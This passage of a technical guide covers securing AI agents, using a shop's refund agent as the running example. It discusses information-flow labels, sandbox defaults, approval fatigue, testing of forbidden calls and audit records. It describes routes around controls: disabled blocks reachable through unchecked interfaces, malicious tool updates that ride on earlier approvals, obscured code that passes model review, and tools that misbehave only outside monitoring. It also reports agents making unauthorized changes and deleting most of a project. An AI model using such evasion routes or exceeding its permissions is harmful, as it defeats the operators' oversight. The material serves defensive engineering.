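The developer also has to mark the tools that need protection:

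```python
@tool(additional_properties={"accepts_untrusted": False})
async def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount_cents: int) -> str: ...
```

Microsoft's May 2026 announcement describes output from tools without labels as trusted, but its later documentation gives untrusted as the default. A team should set `default_integrity` explicitly and confirm the result with a harmless test.

For the shop, the shipped version is both stricter and coarser than the research design. It treats everything the isolated model returns as untrusted, even a yes-or-no answer, so an agent that reads the answer and then requests a refund would break the rule on `issue_refund`. The practical choice is to turn on `approval_on_violation`, which sends those refunds to a person, so the reviewers' error rates apply again.

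The confidentiality label is coarser, with only three levels: public, private and user identity. Two customers' addresses would both be labeled user identity, so the label doesn't specify which customer may receive which address. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead derived an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. In Agent Framework, the shop still needs its own rule to limit lookups to the ticket's order.

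Microsoft also offers a trial mode, set with `enable_policy_enforcement=False`, in which FIDES tracks the labels and records what it would have blocked but lets every call run. A team can use these records to count how many legitimate refunds the rules would interrupt. FIDES provides no protection in this mode, so the agent should use test accounts or keep its existing approval gates.

### CAGE and out-of-date records

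A tool that returns only typed fields, such as an order number, a date and an amount, leaves little room for hostile instructions, but the values can still be wrong. CAGE, the design from Delattre and colleagues discussed earlier, deals with this problem. Its gate reads the typed record and the proposed action and ignores any accompanying text, so an injection in that text can't directly affect the gate's decision, though it can still influence which action the model proposes.

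As a formula, the rule described earlier is:

Allow(*z*, *a*) = 1 only if Safe(*z′*, *a*) = 1 for every *z′* in *B*(*z*)

Here *z* is the record, *a* is the action, and *B*(*z*) contains the versions that a small error could have turned into *z*. In the earlier payment example, the limits were 0.60 and 0.52, and the score could be off by up to 0.10. Any recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 passes when the gate considers each error separately but fails when both occur together.

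Delattre and colleagues tested this on 10,000 decisions based on real card transactions. In 6,032 of them, the action was safe according to the record but unsafe under some plausible error. An exact check of the recorded values allowed all of these, a language model acting as judge allowed 92%, and CAGE's exact version allowed none.

The drawback is that more decisions go to a person. On natural traffic, the exact version cleared 57% of card-transaction decisions automatically. Other versions learn the policy from examples, for cases where nobody can write it as code. These cleared 2% to 14% across the two datasets tested.

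The guarantee also depends on fresh data. In the card data, old values differed from current ones by more than the permitted error after about 10 seconds. The shop can avoid most of this problem by having its payment code read the current order each time it runs.

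## Deciding which controls are on by default

Most of the controls described so far are off until a developer turns them on. Whoever publishes a framework, or writes a company's internal wrapper around one, sets the defaults for people who configure nothing. AutoGen's maintainers changed their defaults in January 2024 and explained why.

### AutoGen's move to Docker

AutoGen's `UserProxyAgent` runs code written by other agents. Before version 0.2.8, code execution was on by default, and the code ran wherever AutoGen was running unless the developer specified otherwise. Microsoft wrote in its announcement of the new version that "it's easy particularly for new users to overlook code-execution risks". Version 0.2.8 therefore set `use_docker` to `True` by default, so that AutoGen ran the code in a container and shut the container down afterwards.

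The maintainers called this a breaking change. A program that had previously worked now stopped with an error if Docker wasn't running. Code that relied on a package installed on the host could also fail if the container didn't have that package. The maintainers had warned users in the previous release's notes, which NewReleases reproduces.

They also acknowledged that "not everyone is concerned about this", especially people trying AutoGen for the first time, and offered three ways out:

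- Setting `code_execution_config` to `False` stops an agent from running code at all.
- Setting `use_docker` to `False` in an agent's configuration runs its code locally.
- Setting the environment variable `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER` to `False` does the same for every agent.

AutoGen made an exception when it was already running in a container, and ran the code in that same container. This protects the host but not the harness, which shares the container with the code the model wrote.

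Within a few releases, the maintainers also turned code execution off by default in AutoGen's general agent class, `ConversableAgent`, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. In *autogen@0.0.7 vulnerabilities*, the security company Snyk lists the old default itself as a vulnerability and says version 0.3.0b1 of the `autogen` package fixed it.

AutoGen's redesign only partly kept Docker as the default. In a February 2025 change note in AutoGen's *magentic-one-cli* (2025), a developer reported that the Magentic-One team of agents was running code locally, and guessed that someone had copied the setting from AutoGen's benchmarking code. That code already ran inside Docker, so the setting was reasonable there, but it was unsafe on an ordinary laptop. The change moved the command-line program to Docker but left the library on local execution "for now" so that existing programs would keep working.

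Version 0.7.2 made Docker the library's default for Magentic-One and added the optional approval function for code, according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/autogen python-v0.7.2*. But Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors* still describes the fallback to local execution covered earlier, so later versions kept the preference for Docker and removed the error that had enforced it.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it limited disruption by letting users who had pinned a different default keep it. It also required Enterprise customers to opt in at first, so that administrators could review the change. This gradual approach works when the new default replaces one check with another. If the old default is unsafe, as AutoGen's was, it leaves existing users exposed for longer.

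### The case for turning controls on

A control that is on by default protects people who never read the documentation. They are the least likely to know it exists, so if it is opt-in, those who need it most tend to go without it.

The other advantage is that turning a control off leaves a trace. If a developer at the shop writes `use_docker=False`, a colleague can find the line and ask whoever added it why. There is no such line to find when nobody thought to add an approval requirement. The trace is harder to spot when the setting is outside the code. `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER`, for example, can be set in a server's configuration, where a code reviewer won't see it.

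Microsoft's sample code for Agent Framework turns approval off, with a comment that this "is for sample brevity", but Microsoft recommends approval in production. If approval were required by default, the sample would need a little more code, but an agent built by carelessly copying it would pause for approval instead of acting.

### The case for leaving them off

The same sample also shows the best argument against requiring approval everywhere. Its tool returns the weather, and asking a person to approve every lookup in production would waste their time and teach them to click "approve" without reading.

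The maintainers of a framework can't tell in advance which functions are dangerous, because the framework receives only a name, a description and a schema for each one. A function called `update_record` might correct a spelling mistake or change a bank account number. Running arbitrary model-written code, however, is risky whatever the program is for, so AutoGen's maintainers could choose a default for it without knowing anything about their users.

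A library can still detect that nobody has made a decision. A framework could refuse to register a tool until the developer states whether it needs approval. A team using Agent Framework can add this rule itself with a small wrapper:

```python
from agent_framework import tool

def shop_tool(*, approval_mode):
    return tool(approval_mode=approval_mode)

@shop_tool(approval_mode="always_require")
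async def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount_cents: int) -> str: ...
```

The wrapper gives `approval_mode` no default, so Python raises an error when the program loads if the developer leaves it out. Developers therefore have to choose a mode for each tool they wrap, but they can still let harmless tools run without an approval prompt. The wrapper doesn't check whether the choice is sensible, and it has no effect on tools defined with the ordinary `@tool`.

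Approval prompts also interrupt programs that run unattended. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called asking before every file write and command "a safe default", but added that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. A nightly job that stops at its first prompt will be unfinished in the morning, and its operator may respond by turning off every prompt.

A strict default can also lead users to the least safe setting when it depends on software they don't have. The code interpreter in CrewAI, another open-source agent framework, required Docker. In a thread on its forum, *Is there any alternative for docker to avoid the below error*, a user without Docker asked for a way around the requirement. One reply suggested `unsafe_mode=True`, which skips the Docker check and runs the code on the user's own machine. The setting's name at least makes it clear that the user is giving up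 safety. One thread doesn't show how common this is.

These objections apply mainly to controls that interrupt people or need extra software. A limit on the refund amount does neither, so the shop has no comparable reason to leave it off.

### What 290 public reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong and colleagues, draws on 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

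They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To assign causes, they first analyzed 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers checked its output and refined the definitions. One report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model's actions | 168 |
| The harness's protections | 218 |
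| The user's review | 105 |

In 80 of the 105 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. These total 111, so at least six reports involved both.

These numbers aren't failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the 290 reports, and people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Some victims never notice the harm, especially when an agent leaks a password. Popular products also attract more reports, so the 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show which is safer.

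The 80 cases of automatic approval, about 28% of the reports, don't show that it raises the risk either. Anthropic's data, discussed below, suggest that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. If other products were similar, about a quarter of the reports would involve automatic approval even if prompts made no difference. The reports and the sessions cover different products and periods, so comparing them can't show whether automatic approval raises the risk.

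The reports are better evidence of how defaults fail. Fixed policies that didn't suit the task contributed to 130 of them. Some were too loose, such as those that let an agent write anywhere in a project and so overwrite a credential file. Others were so strict that people removed them. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection had effectively been on by default, but the user couldn't allow one cleanup without allowing every deletion.

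### What people do with prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that users approved about 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. In the shop's example, where two of 200 calls are injected, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The controlled tests described earlier are stronger evidence of carelessness, because people in them approved most of the dangerous requests.

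Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and many rejections are probably requests for a different approach rather than safety decisions.

Settings data are more revealing because they show how people respond to defaults that annoy them. In Claude Code, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. The share of users with their own rules for allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

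New users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic says experienced users do so roughly twice as often, though they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to move from checking each step to watching for trouble. This can work for a developer at a screen, but the shop's agent runs unattended, and a refund can't be interrupted once it has gone through.

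Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because all the sessions had been flagged. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work. In addition, Anthropic sells the product and used a model to grade the harm. The comparison is weak support for auto mode, but it gives no reason to think approval prompts are the safer default.

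### A sandbox by default, or prompts by default

Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents. Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot had an optional one, and OpenCode had none. The researchers then gave four of the agents 112 simple file tasks and counted how often a person had to respond. Codex started in its sandbox, and the other three relied mainly on prompts and fixed rules.

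| Agent | Tasks completed | Interactions per task inside the project | Interactions per task outside it | Interactions per task overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Copilot | 96% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The overall figures also include tasks that reached files through links. The test program selected "don't ask again" whenever it could, so real users who approve one command at a time would see more prompts. The versions tested were released before auto mode became Claude Code's default.

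The sandbox prevented the most interruptions inside the project, where Codex could work without asking. Outside the project, Codex often tried a command, failed, asked for permission and ran the command again. If a sandbox lets users approve rerunning failed commands outside its limits, unusual actions still depend on an approval prompt.

A second test used 11 commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Codex's sandbox interfered with the commands, and Codex asked to run them outside it. The prompts showed each command but not the damage it would do, so the researchers didn't count them as successful protection.

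Fewer prompts also don't mean less harm. Among reports of incidents and attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, where a sandbox might have helped. In most of the rest, the harm was to files the agent was meant to be able to change. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code's own sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools or MCP servers, which run on the host.

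Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. In 41 of the public reports, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as tests and builds, or failed to protect files inside it.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work freely on files by default, while keeping its changes provisional until the user accepts them. Their system, YoloFS, shows the agent which files each command changed and lets it undo those changes. It asks the user first only about sensitive access, because reading a password can't be undone. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 destructive tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On the ordinary tasks, Claude Code completed 99% and needed 0.4 interactions per task, the same number as Codex. The tasks were small and the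 researchers were testing their own system, but the approach suits file work well. Like other forms of rollback, it can't reverse actions such as refunds.

A sandbox is the better default for model-written code because it keeps working when nobody is paying attention and doesn't require a person to predict what a program will do. Approval prompts make more sense for the few actions that happen outside the sandbox and that a person can judge from the information on the screen.

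The right default also depends on who that person is. Anthropic relied on approval prompts in Claude Code partly because its users were developers who could read commands. For Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, it ran the code in a virtual machine, reasoning that people without technical training shouldn't have to judge shell commands. The shop's customer-service staff can tell whether a refund is reasonable, but probably not whether a Python script is safe.

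### Defaults for three kinds of agent

| | Prototype | Unattended service | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written code | Off, or in a container | In a sandbox, with no way to run outside it | In a container with no network |
| Lookups | Run on test data | Run within fixed limits | Run only for the ticket's order |
| Actions with lasting effects | Simulated, or one prompt each | Run only if fixed rules allow them | Fixed rules, then a person for emails and refunds above $50 |
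| If the sandbox is missing | Stop with an error that lists safe options | Turn off the code tool and alert someone | Turn off the code tool and hold tickets that need it |
| If the reviewer is missing | Don't run the call | Refuse anything that would need a reviewer | Keep the refund or email pending |

The strongest reason to let a prototype run without Docker is that it needs to be easy to start. But a beginner often builds the prototype on a laptop that also holds personal files and saved passwords. Leaving code execution off until the developer chooses where it should run protects those files and passwords while keeping the prototype easy to start. Tools with simulated effects can run freely. When the developer connects a real payment account, the wrapper shown earlier forces a decision about approval.

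An unattended service can't depend on approval prompts, so its limits have to be narrow enough to work without them. Anthropic provides a container setup for running Claude Code this way, with no approval for individual actions. Narrow limits will sometimes block legitimate work. The service should queue blocked tasks for someone to review later, because silent failures would tempt the operator to loosen the rules for everything.

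The shop's agent falls between the two, since it works unattended but employees can answer requests during the day. In the injection example, a person also reviewed every script. The shop can drop that review if the sandbox has no network and contains only one ticket's figures. The script's output has no effect until the agent uses it in a refund or an email, and both have their own checks. Reviewers then have more time for the decisions they understand.

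### When the chosen control is unavailable

When Docker was missing, AutoGen originally raised an error but later only gave a warning. The error is a better default because with only a warning, a developer who chose isolation gets none. Code should run locally only if someone explicitly chooses it.

Claude Code lets the operator decide whether a missing sandbox is a hard failure. According to Claude Almanac, a third-party copy of its documentation, setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it one. The documentation recommends this for organizations that require the sandbox as a security gate. The recommendation also fits any service that runs model-written code unattended, since nobody is there to read a warning.

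An agent can refuse to run code when its sandbox is unavailable and still do other work. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so it was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the machine but kept code execution inside. If the machine fails now, the agent can still answer the user and help find the fault, but it can't run code without isolation.

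If Docker goes down, the shop's harness should likewise remove the Python tool from the agent's list, so the model doesn't keep requesting it, and continue with tickets that need no calculation. It shouldn't switch to a less restricted way of running code.

When no reviewer is available, the harness should generally hold a request rather than refuse it. A refund request that arrives at night can wait until morning, and the payment code should check the order again before paying. The harness must never treat a lack of response as approval. After a day or so, it can pass the ticket to an employee to handle by hand. If the order database is down, the harness can't check the amount, so even a $20 refund has to wait.

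During an outage, people will also feel pressure to turn a control off. The shop should decide beforehand who can do that, for which tool and for how long, and the override should expire automatically. Without a planned exception, someone may disable the control through an environment variable to clear a backlog and forget to turn it back on.

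## Testing the controls before release and after every update

A configuration file shows which controls the shop's developers meant to turn on, but not whether they work. The developers can test the controls by sending calls that the agent's harness should refuse and checking whether any of them take effect. They should use a copy of the agent with a test payment account, test mailboxes and invented customers, so that a failed control does no harm.

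### Listing every route to an effect

The test plan should start from effects, because several tools can have the same one. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining agent controls, points out that the same data could leave through email, a web request, a browser, a shell or another agent. The shop's list might look like this:

| Effect | Routes | Harmless forbidden call | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
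| Refund | Refund tool, specialist agent, resumed run, Python script | $1 on another ticket's test order | Test payment account |
| Email | Email tool, Python script, remote MCP server | A message to a second test mailbox | That mailbox and the mail server's log |
| Reading a customer's record | `find_order`, mounted folder, remote MCP server | A lookup of an invented customer | Database log, folder access log and the server's log |
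| Change to the host's files | Python script, file transfer from the sandbox | A marker file outside the ticket's folder | The host's disk |

A flaw in AutoGPT Platform shows why every route needs its own test. The platform's developers can mark a block as disabled, but two interfaces for running blocks directly didn't check the mark, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24780*, published in January 2026. One disabled block could run code on the server. Version 0.6.44 fixed the flaw.

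Two weeks later, NVD's *CVE-2026-26020* described another route to the same block. The direct route now enforced the mark, but the code that validated graphs (AutoGPT's term for workflows of connected blocks) did not. OSV's *CVE-2026-26020* (2026) lists versions 0.6.46 and 0.6.47 as affected, although both came after the first repair. Version 0.6.48 closed the second route. The security company SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26020* reports that this repair added the check to both graph validation and the execution manager.

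A test that used only the direct route would have passed after the first repair.

### Sending calls that should fail

A script should send the forbidden calls, because a model may ignore an injection and never give the gate anything to refuse. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, used a script in this way to test several controls against 18 violations. For the shop's refunds, a test could look like this:

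```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", REFUND_ROUTES)
def test_refund_only_on_ticket_order(route, payments):
    route.send(order_id="5120", amount_cents=100)  # another ticket's order
    route.send(order_id="4417", amount_cents=100)  # this ticket's order
    payments.wait_until_idle()
    assert payments.refunded("5120") == 0
    assert payments.refunded("4417") == 100
```

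`REFUND_ROUTES` and `payments` stand for the shop's own test code, which resets the payment account before each test and approves the permitted refund if a route requires approval. The permitted refund shows that the route works, because if the payment account were disconnected, the gate would appear to block every forbidden refund. Liu counts timeouts, crashes and failed setups as inconclusive, never as prevention, and the shop should do the same.

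For routes that should be closed completely, such as a refund from the Python sandbox, the developers can repeat the test with the control turned off. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested 88 commands with a sandbox on and off. Turning it off let 45 blocked commands run, and no command that ran with the sandbox on was blocked with it off.

Jing also found that the sandbox could block writes outside the workspace but still allow a file there to be deleted if it was on another disk volume. In Jing's earlier model, the sandbox blocked both. The shop should therefore test reading, writing and deleting separately.

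Developers have to check the result of each test in the system that receives the agent's request. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a security benchmark for workplace agents, counts an attack as successful only if system evidence confirms the effect. Reported failures need the same check, because an agent's statement that it "could not issue the refund" is poor evidence that no money moved. Developers should also wait for queues and automatic retries to finish before checking.

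The approval gate needs two more tests, one that changes the amount after approval and one that uses the same approval twice. Early versions of Jing's system allowed both. The benchmark revealed these two weaknesses and two other defects, none of which had been found in design review.

### Removing one component at a time

Next, the developers should repeat the permitted calls with one component missing at a time. They should run two tests for each component, one where it is missing when the agent starts and one where it becomes unavailable during a run.

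| Component removed | Correct behavior | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | The Python tool is unavailable, and other work continues | A script that would create a marker file leaves nothing on the host |
| Policy file | The harness refuses every call that depends on the policy | The payment account shows no refund |
| Approval service | The refund stays pending | The payment account shows no refund, even after the approval request times out |

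The Docker test would catch AutoGen's fallback to local execution. The policy and approval tests should also cover a damaged file and a service that accepts a request but never responds, since error-handling code may treat these differently from a missing component.

Each fault test should first confirm that the component it targets is unavailable. After a change to Jing's software, one test stopped breaking its target component, so the measured share of faults that led to a refusal fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, even though the system was no worse. Correcting the test restored the figure to 87.5%, but one fault in eight still did not lead to a refusal.

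### Running legitimate tasks

A gate that blocks every call would pass every test of forbidden calls, so the shop also needs to test ordinary tickets, including awkward ones such as a refund of exactly $200 or a customer with two recent orders. For each task that fails, the developers should record whether a rule, a reviewer, the sandbox or an unrelated error stopped it.

Jing's full system wrongly refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 22.2%. The policy gate had approved all six, but the sandbox allowed writes to fewer folders than the policy did. Testing the two controls separately could have missed this mismatch.

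A completed task should also have no unwanted effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks without any injected instructions. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user hadn't authorized. Many of these changes came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask a question and any change counted as a violation. On the clear tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The shop's test should therefore compare all refunds, emails and record changes with the expected list, not just check for the right refund.

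### Four numbers to report

The shop should report four results separately: forbidden calls the model attempted, forbidden calls the gate allowed, forbidden effects that occurred, and legitimate tasks completed. The invented results below show why. Each agent received 100 injected tickets and 100 legitimate ones.

| Agent | Attempted | Allowed by the gate | Effects | Legitimate tasks completed | Interpretation |
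|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | The model resisted, so the gate remains untested |
| B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | The gate blocks too much useful work |
| C | 40 | 0 | 6 | 95 | Six effects bypassed the gate |
| D | 40 | 10 | 0 | 95 | Another control stopped ten calls |

Anyone who reported only attempts would rank agent A first, although its gate might not work at all. In Liu's live tests, for example, hostile text reached a GPT model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's action, so the share of attempts the gate blocked was undefined, not 100%. A DeepSeek model did attempt such actions, and two different gates blocked all ten of its calls.

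The number of calls the gate allowed can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. Agent C looks perfect because the gate has no record of actions that bypass it, while agent D looks unsafe although nothing happened. In Jing's benchmark, 30.8% of 117 disguised dangerous commands got past the rules and approval checks, but adding the sandbox reduced the estimated success rate to 7.7%. Jing counted every request for human approval as granted.

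*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) argues that a single success rate hides the difference between a local deletion and a leak to an outsider. The shop should list each effect that occurred, because a $1 refund and a leaked customer database shouldn't count as equal failures.

### How much zero failures can show

A gate can pass every test and still have a substantial failure rate. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

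*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. ScopeGate's clean results on 48 prepared calls and 29 adaptive attempts would be compatible with failure rates as high as about 6% and 10%, even if the trials had been random. To get the bound below 1%, a team needs 299 clean trials, or 473 trials in total if one fails.

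These bounds assume that the trials are independent and randomly drawn from the calls the gate will face. Sending one call 299 times to a deterministic gate gives no more information than sending it once. Small variations on a call also give less information than the same number of independent calls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* built its 201 tasks from 47 templates and treated the templates as the independent units when it calculated uncertainty. If the shop generated 300 calls from ten templates, and the calls from each template either all passed or all failed, it would have only ten independent trials and an upper bound of 26%.

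Repeated trials are more useful when a model makes the decision. Jing asked three models to judge the same cases five times at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimize randomness. Depending on the model, the answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

Attackers don't choose calls at random, so the bounds are more useful for estimating mistakes in ordinary traffic than for predicting attacks. A gate that fails on one unusual amount in a million could easily pass 299 random tests, but an attacker who discovered that amount could use it every time. Testing another route or an unusual type of value is usually more useful against attackers than testing another hundred similar calls.

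### When an update keeps the old approval

A test result applies only to the versions tested. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a trusted tool receives a malicious update. A harmless version first passed a code review that the researchers had added to each framework. The update kept the tool's name, description, arguments and normal function, but its code also performed an unauthorized action. The model received no hostile instructions and made no extra tool call.

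The researchers tested Gemini CLI 0.62.0, Codex CLI 0.159.3, Claude Code 2.1.284, DeepSeek Harness 0.2.0-rc.2, OpenCode 1.18.34, Pi 0.86.1 and Goose 1.45.0. They did not test AutoGPT, AutoGen, the OpenAI Agents SDK or Semantic Kernel.

In the main experiment, the user asked the agent to clean up some text. The updated tool also tried to send a fake credential to a test receiver, create an order in a test service or overwrite a research note. Kan and colleagues checked the receiver, service or file to confirm each effect, and scored the user's task separately. They ran 100 tasks for each combination of framework and unauthorized action, 2,100 in total.

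The unauthorized action succeeded in more than 99% of these tasks, and the agent returned the correct text in 99.6%. When the update instead added instructions to the tool's description and relied on the model to follow them, the action succeeded in 20.2%. Overall, the paper reports 97.6% attack success and 95.9% task completion for the hidden code.

All seven frameworks, in the tested configurations, could run changed tool code under permissions granted to the old version. Some required approval for each call, but that approval didn't cover the tool's code. A reviewer at the shop could therefore approve a correct $60 refund without learning that the refund tool now also copies the customer's address elsewhere. This finding matters more than the near-perfect success rate, which is unsurprising because the added code runs whenever the tool does. The researchers wrote the tools themselves,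 and the rate doesn't measure how often real updates are malicious.

Kan and colleagues also tested three defenses:

- **Comparing the old and new files** forced a choice between safety and maintenance. A threshold strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones.
- **Having a model review the code** stopped 98.3% of readable malicious updates, but 85.0% of attacks succeeded after the researchers obscured the code.
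- **Monitoring the tool in isolation** detected the unauthorized action in all 30 tests of updated tools and raised no false alarms in 30 tests of harmless ones. However, a version that acted only outside the test environment passed.

The researchers recommend tying permission to the exact code that someone examined. The shop's harness could store a hash of each tool and its dependencies, and refuse to load a changed tool until the developers have reviewed and tested it. The hash only identifies the code, so the tool still needs narrow permissions. The shop can't inspect the code running on a remote MCP server, so it has to rely mainly on limiting the data and credentials it sends there.

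### What to retest

| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tool code or a dependency | What an approved call does | All effects and legitimate tasks involving that tool |
| Tool description or schema | Which calls the model makes and which arguments pass | Injections, argument limits and legitimate tasks |
| The agent's model | Attempts and the way the model fills in arguments | Injections and legitimate tasks |
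| A model that reviews calls | Which calls it allows | Forbidden and permitted calls, each several times |
| Framework or SDK | Defaults, routes, error handling and saved runs | The full procedure |
| Policy or sandbox settings | Which actions are possible | Forbidden calls, missing components and legitimate tasks |

Changing the agent's model doesn't change how a deterministic gate handles a given call, but the new model may send different calls, so the shop can't reuse its earlier results for attempts or completed tasks. A framework update needs the full procedure because it can add a route that the old tests don't include. The procedure should also include a run paused before the update, to confirm that the version marker for saved approvals works.

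The harness should pin package versions so that packages can't update between tests. The test procedure should be automated so that even urgent security fixes can go through it.

### Records that connect an approval to its effect

If the shop later discovers a wrongful refund, an investigator needs to establish who approved what and which payment followed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording the approval's identifier, the number of times the harness has used it, the arguments, hashes of the content and the harness's own timestamps. Surapani and colleagues add the policy decision and the rule that produced it. For the kettle, the linked records could contain:

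```text
Approval:     A-7731, employee 18, 09:14:02, one use
Approved:     issue_refund, order 4417, $60.00, hash 9f2c...
Call:         C-2046, same arguments and hash, use 1 of 1
Policy:       Version 12, refund rule, approval required
Tool:         issue_refund, code hash 61ab...
Request key:  T1093-refund-1
Effect:       Payment provider's refund R-55190, 09:14:05
```

The request key is the idempotency key from the harness. The payment provider receives it too, so an investigator can match the shop's record with the provider's without relying on similar times and amounts. An email's message identifier can serve the same purpose. The records should also link to the screen the reviewer used, since that screen may have omitted something important.

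The harness should save the approval and policy decision before it issues the refund, then add the provider's response. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) presents a system built around this order so that a crash can't leave a payment without a record of the decision behind it. If the harness crashes before saving the response, the investigator can search the provider's records for the request key.

Even a careful record can link an approval to the wrong action. Arslan's system had passed its own audit, but a later experiment showed that it could count an approval for 100 toward a different proposal for 1,000,000. The first fix left five other ways for this to happen. An audit should therefore check that an approval exists, that the executed arguments match the approved ones, and that the approval was not reused.

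The records need their own tests because the agent can behave correctly without them. When Liu removed the audit code from a gate, no additional attacks succeeded, so a test that checked only what the agent did wouldn't have revealed the missing log. Jing found that records also disappeared when several processes wrote to the log at once. The loss was 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A file lock and a safer method of writing reduced it to zero. The shop can send a batch of simultaneous test refunds and check that every payment has exactly one matching approval.

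The log should be stored where neither the agent nor its Python code can alter it. It will also contain personal data, so *Actions with Receipts* (2026) recommends controlling access, collecting no more than necessary and limiting how long the operator keeps the data. Arslan notes that from December 2, 2027, the EU AI Act will require automatic event logging in high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. That would cover a lender using the same framework to assess borrowers, but probably not a refund desk.
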